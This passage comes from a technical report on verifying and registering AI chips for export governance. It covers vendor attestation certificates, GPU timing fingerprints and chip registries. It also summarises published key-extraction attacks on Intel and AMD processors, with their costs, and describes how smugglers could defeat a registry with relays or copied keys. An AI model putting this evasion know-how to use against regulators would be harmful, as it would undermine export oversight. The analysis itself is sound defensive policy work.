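Retirements will probably have little effect on the share with signed identities. In its 2023 financial year, when the A100 was its main AI chip, Nvidia earned about $11.3 billion from AI computing hardware. At $12,000 each, that would have bought about 940,000 A100s, or 0.3 million H100e. Scrapping all of them would raise the share by about one percentage point.

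New sales would reduce Hopper's share far more. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If the 20 million H100e of late 2025 grew at that rate, the total would reach 52 million a year later, and Hopper's share would fall from 23 to 9 per cent even if every Hopper chip kept running. The problem of Hopper GPUs outside confidential computing mode would therefore matter less to a regulator who waited, although millions of them would still exist.

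In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 65.5 per cent of the new computing power in Voronoi's ranking. If it kept that share through 2026 and all its new chips had certificates, the proportion of total computing power with signed identities would stay at about 65 per cent. If Nvidia supplied half of the new computing power instead, that proportion would fall to about 55 per cent.

Google is the main reason it might fall. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. These provided twice as much computing power as the previous quarter's shipments, and about twice as much as all of Google's TPUs in the last quarter of 2025.

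But the whole market has been growing almost as fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that quarterly sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly doubling every three quarters. If that trend held, TPUs still made up about 22 per cent of new computing power in the third quarter of 2026, the same share as three quarters earlier.

This could change. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) describes planned output comparable to Nvidia's projected shipments. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) also forecasts that custom chips will gain share, and reports solid growth at Huawei and Cambricon. But Cambricon is starting from a very low base. Its reported target of 500,000 chips for 2026 would equal only about 130,000 H100e if every chip performed like the Siyuan 590.

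A missing certificate matters less for a chip that never leaves its designer's buildings. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had the most, largely because of its TPUs. An inspector could start with the inventories of a few such companies. But TPUs are becoming harder to account for this way because Google has begun selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

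### Recognising a GPU by its behaviour

Chips made to the same design differ physically, and researchers have used the resulting small differences in timing to recognise individual GPUs without a key or certificate. These measurements form a hardware fingerprint, which should be similar each time it is taken on one GPU and different on any other.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, use a race between different parts of the GPU. A GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs (132 in an H200). The test works as follows:

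1. A server sends the GPU a seed, a number that determines the details of the test.
2. In each round, the seed selects one thread of execution on each SM and gives it a short delay.
3. The selected threads race to read a shared counter and add 1 to it. The value that each thread reads shows when it arrived relative to the others.
4. After many rounds, the recorded values form the fingerprint *x*.
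5. The server compares *x* with each fingerprint *y* that it recorded earlier for the same seed, using the distance d(*x*, *y*) = Σ|*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|. The smallest distance gives the best match.

Like a nonce, the seed stops someone from replaying a saved answer.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds. They used eight of each ten runs to register the GPU and the other two to test recognition. They identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time from a single test run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

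Twenty-four GPUs are too few to predict performance in a large register. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the paired test extends down to 98.5 per cent accuracy, at which the test would misidentify 1,500 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000. A larger register would also contain more near matches. But an inspector usually knows which GPU is supposed to be answering, so doesn't need to search the whole register. The inspector would need to know how often the test accepts a substitute or rejects the right GPU, and neither rate can be worked out from its accuracy in picking the nearest match.

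Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured delays inside the GPU instead. All the SMs share a fast memory called the L2 cache, which has many sections, or slices. Some SMs are farther from a given slice than others. The delay, in clock cycles, is approximately

*L*(*s*, *r*) = μ + *a*(*s*) + *b*(*r*)

where μ is the average delay, *a*(*s*) depends on the SM and *b*(*r*) on the slice. This formula explained 87 per cent of the variation on an L40. Delays ranged from 222 to 339 cycles, while repeated measurements typically differed by less than 0.01 cycles.

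Two L40s had almost the same average delay (277.5 and 277.8 cycles) but different patterns of delay across their SMs, and a classifier distinguished them every time. The differences probably come from small variations in manufacturing and from which SMs Nvidia switched off, since the full design has 144 SMs and each L40 uses 142. The pattern of average delays stayed the same during an hour at full load.

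Finer details did change with load. Alpay and Başaran trained a model to recognise which SM was running the test. When trained on data from an idle GPU, the model was right only 8.5 per cent of the time on a busy one. Training it on data from the busy GPU raised this to 91.4 per cent. An inspector might therefore need to register a GPU under several workloads.

### Telling models apart is easier

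Alpay and Alpay tested a similar method on five rented GPUs, each a different model. The map of delays on an RTX 5090 barely changed over six hours at full load. They also distinguished that card from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100 per cent accuracy.

This second result is weak evidence that the classifier can recognise individual chips. The two cards differ in design, with 170 SMs in the RTX 5090 and 188 in the RTX PRO 6000. The classifier compared only the shape of the delay patterns, but it may still have learned to recognise the model rather than the individual chip. Alpay and Alpay did not test two cards of the same model.

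The method could detect when a cloud company charges for one GPU model and supplies another. On a B200, the streaming multiprocessors form two groups of 74, and reaching memory on the other group's side takes about 30 extra cycles. An H200 has two groups of 66 with a similar penalty, while the older V100 shows no such division.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes using rounding errors to identify a GPU's model. Different GPU models add long lists of numbers in different orders, which leads to slightly different rounding errors. Chips of the same model make the same errors, so a verifier could detect a different model but not the replacement of one H100 with another.

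### How a fingerprint compares with a signed key

A signature from a device identity key is much stronger evidence than a fingerprint, because nobody can feasibly forge the signature without the key. A fingerprint depends on the less certain assumption that nobody can predict or simulate the GPU's behaviour well enough to fake it. Tee and Happel acknowledge that establishing this would take repeated attempts to break the test. Alpay and Alpay also call vendor attestation stronger where it is available. They protect their measurements only with a hash, which anyone can compute.

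Registration is also harder with Tee and Happel's method. Once a vendor has signed a chip's certificate in the factory, the chip can answer any number of nonces, whereas this method requires someone to run each seed on the GPU in advance. One check a week for five years would need 260 unused seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, registration would take about an hour and 40 minutes per GPU. Unlike a register of public keys, the stored answers would also have to remain secret, because a thief who had them could answer future challenges without the GPU.

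An important advantage of a fingerprint is that it has no private key to steal. Tee and Happel propose it for cases where an owner with laboratory equipment might extract the key from a chip. An inspector could ask for both a signature and a fingerprint, so that a stolen key alone would not be enough. But Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, large temperature changes or years of use.

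The slow test also makes it harder to estimate a GPU's location from response times. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If an owner found a way to run the 2.9-second test 1 per cent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres.

A fingerprint also does not show who made a chip. Whoever registers the chip has to establish that it is genuine, for example by inspecting the server in person. An inspector could do this without a certificate for an A100, but the tests that distinguished GPUs of the same model used only L40s and H200s, and the H200 already has a signed identity. TPUs, Trainium and Huawei's chips, which account for much of the gap in coverage, would need separate tests because the published tests run on Nvidia's software.

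## What do the certificates state, and what would chip governance need besides?

The certificates for Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips identify a device and describe its firmware. A governance identity system would let an authority know which chips exist, who holds them and where they are. That also requires facts that change after a chip leaves the factory, and none of the certificates contain them.

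### The certificates side by side

The table compares Intel's PCK certificate and AMD's VCEK certificate with the equivalent information for an Nvidia GPU. Some of the Nvidia entries come from the token that the company's attestation service issues, because Nvidia describes the token's claims in more detail than its certificates' fields.

| | Intel PCK certificate | AMD VCEK certificate | Nvidia GPU |
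|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6-byte code for the processor type | Name and silicon revision, such as Milan-B0 | Code name, such as GB100 (token) |
| Unique identifier | PPID, 16 bytes, plus a platform instance ID on multi-socket machines | Hardware ID, 64 bytes, or 8 bytes from Turin onwards | 48-digit `ueid` (token) |
| Firmware level | 18 version values | Four version numbers, or five from Turin onwards | Firmware identifier (attestation certificate), driver and VBIOS versions (token) |
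| Validity | About 7 years | 7 years | Until the year 9999 in a published sample |
| Owner, buyer, country, export class, performance, printed serial number | None of these | None of these | None of these in the token |

Nvidia's certificates may contain details missing from the token, such as a serial number. They are unlikely to name a GPU's owner, because Nvidia certifies the GPU during manufacture, often before anyone knows who will own it.

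Intel's and AMD's certificates include "US" in the subject's address, along with Santa Clara, California, where both companies have their headquarters. The address would be the same wherever the processor was, so it could mislead someone searching the certificates for the chip's country.

A regulator may not be able to work out a chip's export class from the model name in Nvidia's token, which seems to be the code name of the silicon, not the name of the product. The H100 and H20 are both Hopper chips, but on the scale that US export rules use, the H100 rates about 15,800 and the H20 rates 2,368. If their tokens contain the same code name, the regulator could not use it to tell them apart. The VBIOS version might distinguish them, but the regulator would need a list from Nvidia of which versions belong to which product.

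Invoices, packing lists and warranty records generally use the printed serial number, so someone investigating a missing shipment would start with a list of those numbers. To find the matching device keys, the investigator would need help from a company that had recorded both, most likely the chipmaker or the server maker.

### Why ownership and location belong in a registry

An issuer cannot edit a certificate after signing it, since any change invalidates the signature. Suppose Nvidia put the first buyer's name in a GPU's certificate, and the GPU then changed owners three times. Nvidia would have to sign three more certificates, and all four would have valid signatures. Even if Nvidia revoked the older ones, an owner could still send one of them to any verifier that did not check for revocations.

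The manufacturer doesn't know most of these facts when it makes the chip. Nvidia may sell a GPU to a server maker, which sells the finished server to a distributor, which sells it to a cloud company. A chip's export class can also change while the chip stays where it is. Nvidia sold the H800 to China until October 2023, when new US rules stopped the sales, so a certificate that described the chip as exportable would have been wrong from then on. Including the owner's name and address would also create a privacy problem, because everyone who rents a chip and checks its identity receives its certificate.

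A separate registry avoids these problems. The authority keeps one entry for each chip, filed under an identifier that comes with the chip's attestation:

entry(*ID*) = (public key, holder, site, date, status)

When someone sells the chip, the authority records the new holder and keeps the old entry. The vendor's certificate doesn't change and is needed only to prove that the chip answering a nonce is the one with that identifier. In its guide to the Intel Unique Platform ID, Intel suggests the same approach for office computers, with a company collecting its devices' identifiers and keeping its own list of which employee uses each one.

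Google already runs a registry of this kind for its servers that support TDX. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial for customers, goes through a lookup:

1. The customer's virtual machine obtains a quote containing a nonce, and a program checks the quote up to Intel's root certificate.
2. The program takes the PPID from the PCK certificate.
3. It downloads the record that Google has filed under that PPID in public storage.
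4. It computes a hash of the virtual machine's project number, zone and instance number, and compares this with a value in the quote. A match shows that the quote belongs to this virtual machine and not to another.

The record in the tutorial has only two fields. One is the zone, "us-central1", which is a region and not a particular building. The other is when Google last provisioned the machine's attestation certificates, here 17 February 2026. If Google moved the server, it could correct the zone without asking Intel for a new certificate.

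Flashbots, which develops software for blockchain networks, already uses these records. Its verification library can check with a single web request whether a quote came from one of Google's machines. But Google writes the records about its own servers, so a regulator who suspected Google of hiding a move could not use them to check.

### What a governance identity system needs

The next table lists eight requirements for such a system and how far the Intel, AMD and Nvidia chains meet them.

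| Requirement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and hard to copy | Supplied | Each device has its own private key, which nobody can work out from its certificate |
| Linked to shipping records | Missing | The certificates do not match device identifiers to printed serial numbers or shipments |
| Linked to a holder | Missing | No certificate for a single chip names its owner or buyer |
| Linked to a place | Missing | A valid signature can come from anywhere |
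| Countable | Partly supplied | A regulator can recognise duplicates, but has no public list of all the chips |
| Withdrawable | Partly supplied | Intel and Nvidia can revoke one device's certificate, but AMD's lists cannot single out a chip, and revocation does not stop a chip from computing |
| Transferable | Partly supplied | The identity normally survives a sale, but nobody has to record the new holder |
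| Checkable without the vendor | Partly supplied | Anyone with the root certificate can check signatures offline, but revocations and reference values come from the vendor |

A certificate valid until the year 9999 will probably last longer than its signature method remains secure, so a registry also needs a way to link a chip's old key to a new one.

Two of the missing links, to shipments and to holders, mainly require record-keeping. Chipmakers test and package every chip and know who bought it from them, so they could give a regulator a list of device identifiers, printed serial numbers and first buyers. Later buyers would have to report each resale. The link to a place is harder to keep accurate, because chips can be moved overnight.

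A regulator can use the signatures to establish the minimum number of GPUs that a company has access to, but not the maximum. If a company has to show that it still has 1,000 GPUs, it cannot do so with 900, because each GPU can sign only with its own key. Borrowing another 100 would not help if the regulator had recorded which 1,000 to expect. But a company that claims to have only 1,000 GPUs could have another 500 that it never connects to the regulator's software.

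### An illustrative registry with 500 diverted GPUs

Suppose a registry records the export of 10,000 GPUs to one buyer, with each GPU's identifier, its public key and the address of the data centre. The buyer installs 9,500 of them and secretly sends 500 to another country. Once a month, the regulator sends every GPU a nonce through software at the registered site. On any day, 2 per cent of the GPUs at the site, or 190, are switched off or under repair. These figures are invented.

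| What the 500 diverted GPUs do | Valid answers | Silent GPUs | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 9,310 | 690 | An unusually large number of missing answers, with the identifier of each GPU |
| Answer openly from the new site | 9,810 | 190 | Normal results, unless the network addresses look wrong |
| Answer through a relay at the registered site | 9,810 | 190 | Normal results from the expected network address |

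If the diverted GPUs stay silent, the regulator has a list of 690 GPUs, of which 72 per cent are gone. Missing answers alone don't show which ones, so an inspector visits the data centre, picks five GPUs from the list at random and asks the owner to produce each one. The inspector connects each GPU to a working server and sends it a nonce. If a GPU is too badly damaged to answer, the inspector has to fall back on its printed serial number. The chance that all five turn out to be at the site is

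(190 × 189 × 188 × 187 × 186) ÷ (690 × 689 × 688 × 687 × 686) ≈ 0.0015

The inspector would therefore discover the diversion more than 99.8 per cent of the time. The inspector would have to check about 126 GPUs to have the same chance when choosing from all 10,000. The registry makes the inspection about 25 times smaller, though it does not prove a crime here.

If the diverted GPUs respond openly, every signature is genuine and the monthly count looks normal. The regulator learns that the 500 chips still work and that someone is willing to connect them. A foreign network address might reveal the diversion, but the new holder could easily hide it. Visiting the GPUs that don't respond would no longer help either, since all 190 are at the site.

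The registry could still expose these GPUs if the new holder rents them out. A customer who checks a GPU's identity could look it up in the registry and find that the registered holder is a different company in a different country. The customer would need access to the registry and a reason to report the mismatch.

In the last case, the buyer leaves a small computer at the registered site that forwards each nonce abroad and sends back the reply, so the answers appear to come from the right building. The regulator would need other evidence, such as an unannounced count of the GPUs in the racks or, within limits, a measurement of how long the answers take to arrive.

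In all three cases, the regulator depends on someone connecting the GPUs to the monthly check. A certificate lets a regulator recognise a chip that reports, but it cannot make the chip report. A registry would therefore need a law or licence condition that obliges owners to answer, with a penalty for failing to do so without explanation and a procedure for reporting broken GPUs. Without that procedure, the owner of the 190 idle GPUs would face the same suspicion every month as a smuggler.

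### How a regulator could add its own record

A regulator can sign a statement about a key or identifier that the vendor has already certified, so it doesn't need to create keys inside chips. Data-centre operators can do the same for their own fleets. The statement could be an X.509 certificate for the device's public key, stored in a database or in a spare slot on the device. The Open Compute Project's provisioning draft describes this for any "PKI owner" (a party with its own root key). The statement could also be a simpler signed record that names the chip and its holder.

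Intel has designed a record of this second kind. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a file in which an issuer states that a machine belongs to a named owner. In essence, the issuer computes

σ = Sign(*sk*, (*P*, *O*, *t*₁, *t*₂))

where *sk* is the issuer's private key, *P* is the machine's platform instance ID, *O* is the owner's name, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the dates between which the statement is valid. The owner's name should preferably be an Internet domain that the owner controls, since no two organisations can have the same one.

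If the hospital from the earlier examples received such an endorsement for a rented server, its verifier would do the following:

1. It checks the server's quote and certificates up to Intel's root, as usual.
2. It checks the endorsement's signature and the issuer's certificate chain, using an issuer root that the hospital obtained separately.
3. It compares the platform instance ID in the quote with *P*.
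4. It confirms that the date falls between *t*₁ and *t*₂ and that the issuer's certificates are also valid.
5. It reports the names of the owner and the issuer, and the hospital decides whether to accept them.

Intel does not sign these endorsements. Bronk and colleagues expect cloud companies, other owners or fleet managers to sign them, but the format allows the issuer and the owner to be different organisations, so a regulator or an auditor could issue them if verifiers chose to trust its root certificate. The standard file has room for only one fact about the machine, the owner's name. A regulator that also wanted to include a site or an export licence number would have to publish its own version of the format.

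The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's software for creating endorsements gives them a five-year lifetime by default, so if the owner sold a server after two months, its endorsement would keep naming the old owner for another four years and ten months. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, perhaps matched to Intel's security updates. An issuer can also sign each batch of endorsements under a separate intermediate authority and revoke that authority. This invalidates the whole batch, so withdrawing one endorsement from a batch of 100 would mean signing 99 replacements.

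They also recommend an SGX factory reset when a server changes owners, because the old endorsement will not match the new platform instance ID. This works well between honest companies, but a smuggler who wanted the server to appear to still belong to the original buyer would not reset it.

If a smuggler did reset the server, it would have no matching endorsement, and a strict verifier would reject it. The regulator might still be able to trace it. According to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, the first version of Intel's software for owners can extract the registration IDs of individual processors from a machine's platform manifest. These IDs probably survive a reset. If they do, a regulator who received the manifests from before and after the reset could see that both came from the same processors.

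*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out a more basic weakness in endorsements, which show only that a machine was in a company's inventory at one point in time. A dishonest operator could carry an endorsed server out of the building, and its attestations would keep passing until the endorsement expired or the company updated its records. The paper also notes that other chipmakers could adopt Intel's design. None seems to have done so yet. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain network that uses protected hardware, reports no equivalent for AMD's processors.

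Intel's endorsements cover an AI server's CPUs but not its GPUs. A regulator could sign a similar record for an Nvidia GPU, listing its public device identity key, its holder, its site, a licence number and an end date. The regulator could collect the keys from Nvidia when the GPUs ship, or directly from each GPU during an inspection. A verifier would check a fresh signature from the GPU through the certificate chain to Nvidia's root, then look for a current record signed by the regulator.

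Such a record could travel with the GPU, so a cloud customer or a foreign customs officer could check it without access to the full registry. The registry would be more up to date, because a signed record cannot reflect later sales. A regulator could combine the two by keeping the registry private and issuing signed records from it that expire after about a month.

Records of this kind put pressure on owners only when other people insist on registered GPUs. A cloud company would have a reason to register its GPUs if its customers refused to use unregistered ones, but a laboratory that trained its own models on smuggled GPUs would have no such customers and could ignore the system.

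### Proof of Cloud: an outside registry of inspected machines

Proof of Cloud is an alliance of companies that maintains a list of processors and the data centres where its members have found them. Protected hardware such as TDX is not designed to resist an attacker who can open the server, so the members want evidence that a machine is in a guarded building before they trust its attestation. The list is the closest existing example of a third party adding location records to vendor-signed identities.

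*Proof of Cloud*, a page by the member company iExec, lists eleven members: iExec, Secret Network, Phala Network, Automata, Primus, Nillion, zkP2P, Oasis, Flashbots, zkVerify and Aleph Cloud. Most of them build blockchain networks or services for them. None is a chipmaker, government or large American cloud company. Membership may have changed, since the essay from Ritual urges Automata to join. Several members run their own services on protected hardware, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

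According to zkVerify (2025), itself a member, members check a machine through audits, visits to the facility and attestation, and several of them must sign each entry before it goes into the registry. The registry is meant to be append-only, so that members can add entries but cannot quietly change old ones. It covers machines with Intel's SGX or TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

The alliance held its first official verification ceremony at Devconnect, a conference for blockchain developers. Phala's founders, Secret Network's chief executive and zkVerify took part. They attested five machines at two European hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb, roughly as follows:

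1. They prepared the scripts in advance to avoid mistakes.
2. They sent random challenges to the machines.
3. They verified the machines' TDX quotes as they arrived.
4. They shared hashes of the results, so that each participant could confirm that the others had the same ones.
5. They exchanged the files for a later audit.

The random challenges show that the answers were fresh, but not that they came from the machines in the building. Evidence of where they came from depends on the people who visited the building.

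zkVerify expected a sixth machine to follow within weeks. The current size of the registry is hard to establish. zkVerify describes it as open to anyone's inspection, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the alliance's website would check a quote that someone submitted, while the public log had no interface for searching it. An outsider could therefore ask about one machine but could not count them all.

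The alliance has planned three levels of assurance. The first, inspection by human witnesses, was the only one in use when the Ritual employee wrote the essay. The second would use the protocol from the paper *Proof of Cloud*, which shares the alliance's name. The protocol ties a protected virtual machine to the TPM of the server beneath it, so a quote from one machine and a TPM report from another would not match. The third level would monitor machines continuously.

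The essay argues that the first level does not scale, because witnesses have to verify every processor. That is true for a small alliance, but a government might manage to check them all once. The roughly 6.8 million H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs sold by October 2025 would fill about 850,000 servers with eight GPUs each. If a team could check 50 servers a day, which is only a guess, 68 teams would need a year of 250 working days. They would then have to start again, since owners could have moved any of the servers after they were checked.

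Phala makes the stronger claim that anyone can confirm the physical location of every one of its servers and can "detect and revoke compromised or relocated hardware immediately." This is hard to believe when the system relies only on human witnesses, because someone has to notice that a server is gone before anyone can revoke its entry. If the owner moved a server the day after an inspection, it would keep producing valid quotes with the same identifier.

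Even members have been cautious about relying on the registry. Secret Network (2026) wrote in January that it would "consider requiring" Proof of Cloud for machines with Intel's Xeon Scalable processors as the project matured. It also planned to admit machines with an Intel ownership endorsement, which would let a hosting company vouch for its own servers without waiting for a visit.

The registry is also incomplete for tracking AI chips because it lists processors but not the GPUs installed alongside them. The witnesses could record each GPU's identifier during the same visit, but the alliance does not seem to have announced plans to do so.

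## Can a chip's identity be stolen or used from somewhere else?

Both are possible. Researchers have copied signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors, and a genuine chip will sign a nonce sent over a network from anywhere. How much this matters depends on the adversary.

Intel and AMD designed their protections for cloud tenants who distrust the provider's software but trust its physical security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google data centres with armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker there would have to carry equipment in, attach it to a running server and get the data out. In export enforcement, the suspect owns the server and can spend a month working on it.

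Nvidia promised somewhat more protection than Intel or AMD. Its white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists basic physical attacks among those the H100 should resist, including devices that intercept data on memory connections, but excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks. However, the H100 relies on the Intel or AMD processor to protect the server's main memory, and both companies exclude attacks that use such devices from their protections.

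### Which keys researchers have obtained

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks disclosed in autumn 2025, all used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the processor. They exploited the fact that the processors' memory encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address.

According to Keysight (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used WireTap to obtain the attestation key of an Intel quoting enclave, which let them forge SGX quotes. They used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and received its shared secret.

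Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham, gave read and write access to protected memory on Intel and AMD machines. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), say WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the PCK, which sits one link above the attestation key in Intel's certificate chain, from a machine that Intel's software rated fully up to date. With the PCK, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign quotes for computers with no protection. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts.

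On AMD's newest processors, they recovered only the signing keys of a program running inside a protected virtual machine, not the VCEK, the key that identifies the chip.

Other researchers have taken AMD's identity secrets by attacking the Secure Processor. Shen and Qin report that a team led by Robert Buhren extracted the old CEK through outdated firmware in 2019, and in 2021 disturbed the power supply to obtain the CEK or VCEK seeds on three generations of processors. A similar technique later worked against firmware TPMs in consumer machines.

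An attack that Shen and Qin published in May 2026 recovers the root seed of a Milan processor without opening the server. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which an owner has. AMD dealt with the flaw in 2021, but the chip's permanent start-up code cannot refuse older firmware, so an owner can go back to a vulnerable version. Attestation would normally reveal this rollback, but an owner with the root seed can compute the VCEK for any firmware version and sign a false report that the chip is running the newest.

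The VLEK, which identifies a cloud provider, is not a safer alternative to the VCEK. The VCEK protects the VLEK on its way to the server, so Shen and Qin write that the VLEK inherits the VCEK's security.

| Attack | Processor | What the researchers obtained | Access | Stated cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhren's team, 2019 | AMD, first EPYC generation | CEK | Software | Not stated |
| Buhren's team, 2021 | AMD, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | CEK or VCEK seeds | Physical | Not stated |
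| WireTap, 2025 | Intel, third-generation Xeon | Attestation key | Physical | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel and AMD with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory | Physical | About $50 |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel, fifth-generation Xeon | PCK | Physical | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | AMD Zen 5 | A program's keys, not the chip's | Physical | Under $1,000 |
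| Shen and Qin, 2026 | AMD Milan | Root seed | Software | Not stated |

The times describe the attack itself, not the months of research behind it.

An attacker can also get false reports without stealing a key. Fabricked, another attack from 2026, misuses the connections inside AMD processors during start-up. Tom's Hardware reports that it needs only software, works every time and can forge attestation reports. This is as bad for a tenant as a stolen key, but less serious for a registry, because the attack does not give one chip the identity of another.

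### How the vendors replied

Intel's 2025 announcement on *TEE.fail* confirmed that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, and repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update can change how existing processors encrypt memory, so these processors will remain vulnerable.

AMD says it plans no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail. It responded to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

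AMD's reply to the Milan attack is harder to defend, because that attack needs no physical access. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the attack's first step a legacy problem that firmware had fixed in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported that they had extracted the root seed, AMD answered that no action was necessary, since the attack depended on that first step. This makes sense if the owner wants to keep the server secure, but an owner who wants the key can install the older firmware.

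AMD has since been more forthcoming about a physical attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) covers a way to run unauthorised code on the Secure Processor. AMD considered the attack outside the threat model but still released fixes for every EPYC generation from Milan to Turin. The Milan update did not change the bootloader's security version, so a verifier cannot use that number to tell whether the update is installed and apparently has to check a separate bit in the report.

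Intel (2026) describes an optional memory protection mode that stores a short check value with each line of memory so that the processor can detect altered data. An attacker who alters memory, as in Battering RAM, would have to get past this check, but the check would not detect an attacker who only reads memory traffic, as in WireTap and TEE.fail.

None of these notices mentions revoking a certificate. Intel did act against at least one key in November 2025, but AMD's lists cannot single out a Milan chip whose seed has leaked.

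### What TEE.fail did to Nvidia attestation

Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no hardware protection. The keys they took were Intel's, and none came from an Nvidia GPU. They exploited a weak link between two separate pieces of evidence.

When the hospital from the earlier examples rents a protected virtual machine with a GPU, it receives a TDX quote from the processor and a report from the GPU. Intel describes the two as independent environments whose evidence has traditionally come from two different services. The hospital joins them by the following reasoning:

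1. The quote shows that approved software is running inside a protected virtual machine.
2. That software sent the nonce to the GPU it was using and passed on the answer.
3. The GPU's report therefore describes the GPU that will process the hospital's data.

The second statement depends entirely on the first. With a stolen PCK, an attacker can sign a quote that describes approved software while running their own. That software can then collect a report from a GPU in another computer. The GPU's signature, certificates and nonce are all genuine, but nothing in the report ties the GPU to the attacker's machine. The researchers demonstrated this on two applications built with software from Phala, one for running code notebooks and one for chatting with a language model.

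An obvious fix is to put the GPU's report inside the processor's quote. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a computing network that does this. The virtual machine collects the GPU's report, adds a description of the server, and places both in the part of the quote reserved for the user's data. One Intel signature then covers everything, and the network takes a machine offline if any check fails.

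This prevents someone from later pairing a genuine quote with a GPU report from elsewhere. It does not help once the PCK has leaked, because the thief can put any GPU's report into a quote he signs himself. The newer standards TEE-IO and TDISP let the processor and an attached device authenticate each other more directly, but Yin and Wang did not test those connections on Blackwell and left them for later work. Even with these standards, a remote customer would presumably learn the outcome from a report signed with a processor key.

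Breaks in Nvidia attestation matter less for a registry of GPUs than headlines suggest. If a regulator sends a nonce and gets a valid signature from a particular GPU, then that GPU exists, works and has just responded. The signature no longer gives any assurance about which server the GPU is in or what software that server is running.

### Has anyone extracted an Nvidia GPU's own key?

No published attack seems to have extracted a device identity key from an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Gu and colleagues list several kinds of published attack on Nvidia GPUs, including electromagnetic leakage, cache timing and code injection, but none that steals an identity key.

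*GPUBreach* (2026) recovered private keys from the memory of a workstation GPU in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Those keys belonged to another program that was using the GPU at the time. The attack did not involve the chip's identity key.

The autumn 2025 attacks would be difficult to transfer to an H100. They depend on a socket between the processor and its memory, and an H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU. Traffic between the H100 and the server crosses an exposed connection, but Nertney explains that its encryption changes with every message, so repeated data looks different each time.

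According to Nertney, who is more specific on this point than Nvidia's terms of service, Nvidia burns the private key into the H100's fuses during manufacture, keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. If the factory follows this procedure, a thief could not get the private keys from Nvidia's records and would have to attack each GPU individually. Outsiders have only Nvidia's word for this, and the statement covers the H100, not later generations.

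The absence of a published extraction is only modest evidence that the protections are strong, because far more researchers have studied Intel's and AMD's, which have been on sale for longer. An export smuggler or a government that found a method would also have no reason to publish it.

### A copied key in a registry

If the buyer in the earlier example had copied the 500 GPUs' keys before secretly sending the GPUs abroad, an ordinary computer at the registered site could have signed every monthly nonce. The regulator would have received 500 valid answers from the right building, with no suspicious delay. The GPUs could have run abroad without ever connecting to a verifier.

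The most useful sign of misuse is the same identity appearing in two places. If the new holder rents out the GPUs and a customer checks one, the same public key will have been used in two countries, perhaps within the same minute. Nvidia might notice this before the regulator does, through its certificate status service. But a network address shows the verifier's location, not the GPU's, and if the new holder never attests, there is no second use to detect.

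An inspector at the site could ask to see the chip or require work that only a real GPU can do, such as producing the timing fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested.

A stolen key stays useful for longer with some vendors than others. An Intel PCK belongs to one patch level, so it loses its "OK" status when Intel next raises the required patch level, and the thief has to attack the machine again. An AMD root seed does not go out of date in this way. A stolen Nvidia identity key would work until Nvidia revoked its certificate.

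### A genuine chip that answers from elsewhere

Someone can relay a GPU's answers through a computer at the registered site, as in the earlier registry example, without stealing anything. Alpay and Alpay point out that vendor attestation does not cover a machine's physical location, so the relay is consistent with everything the GPU has signed.

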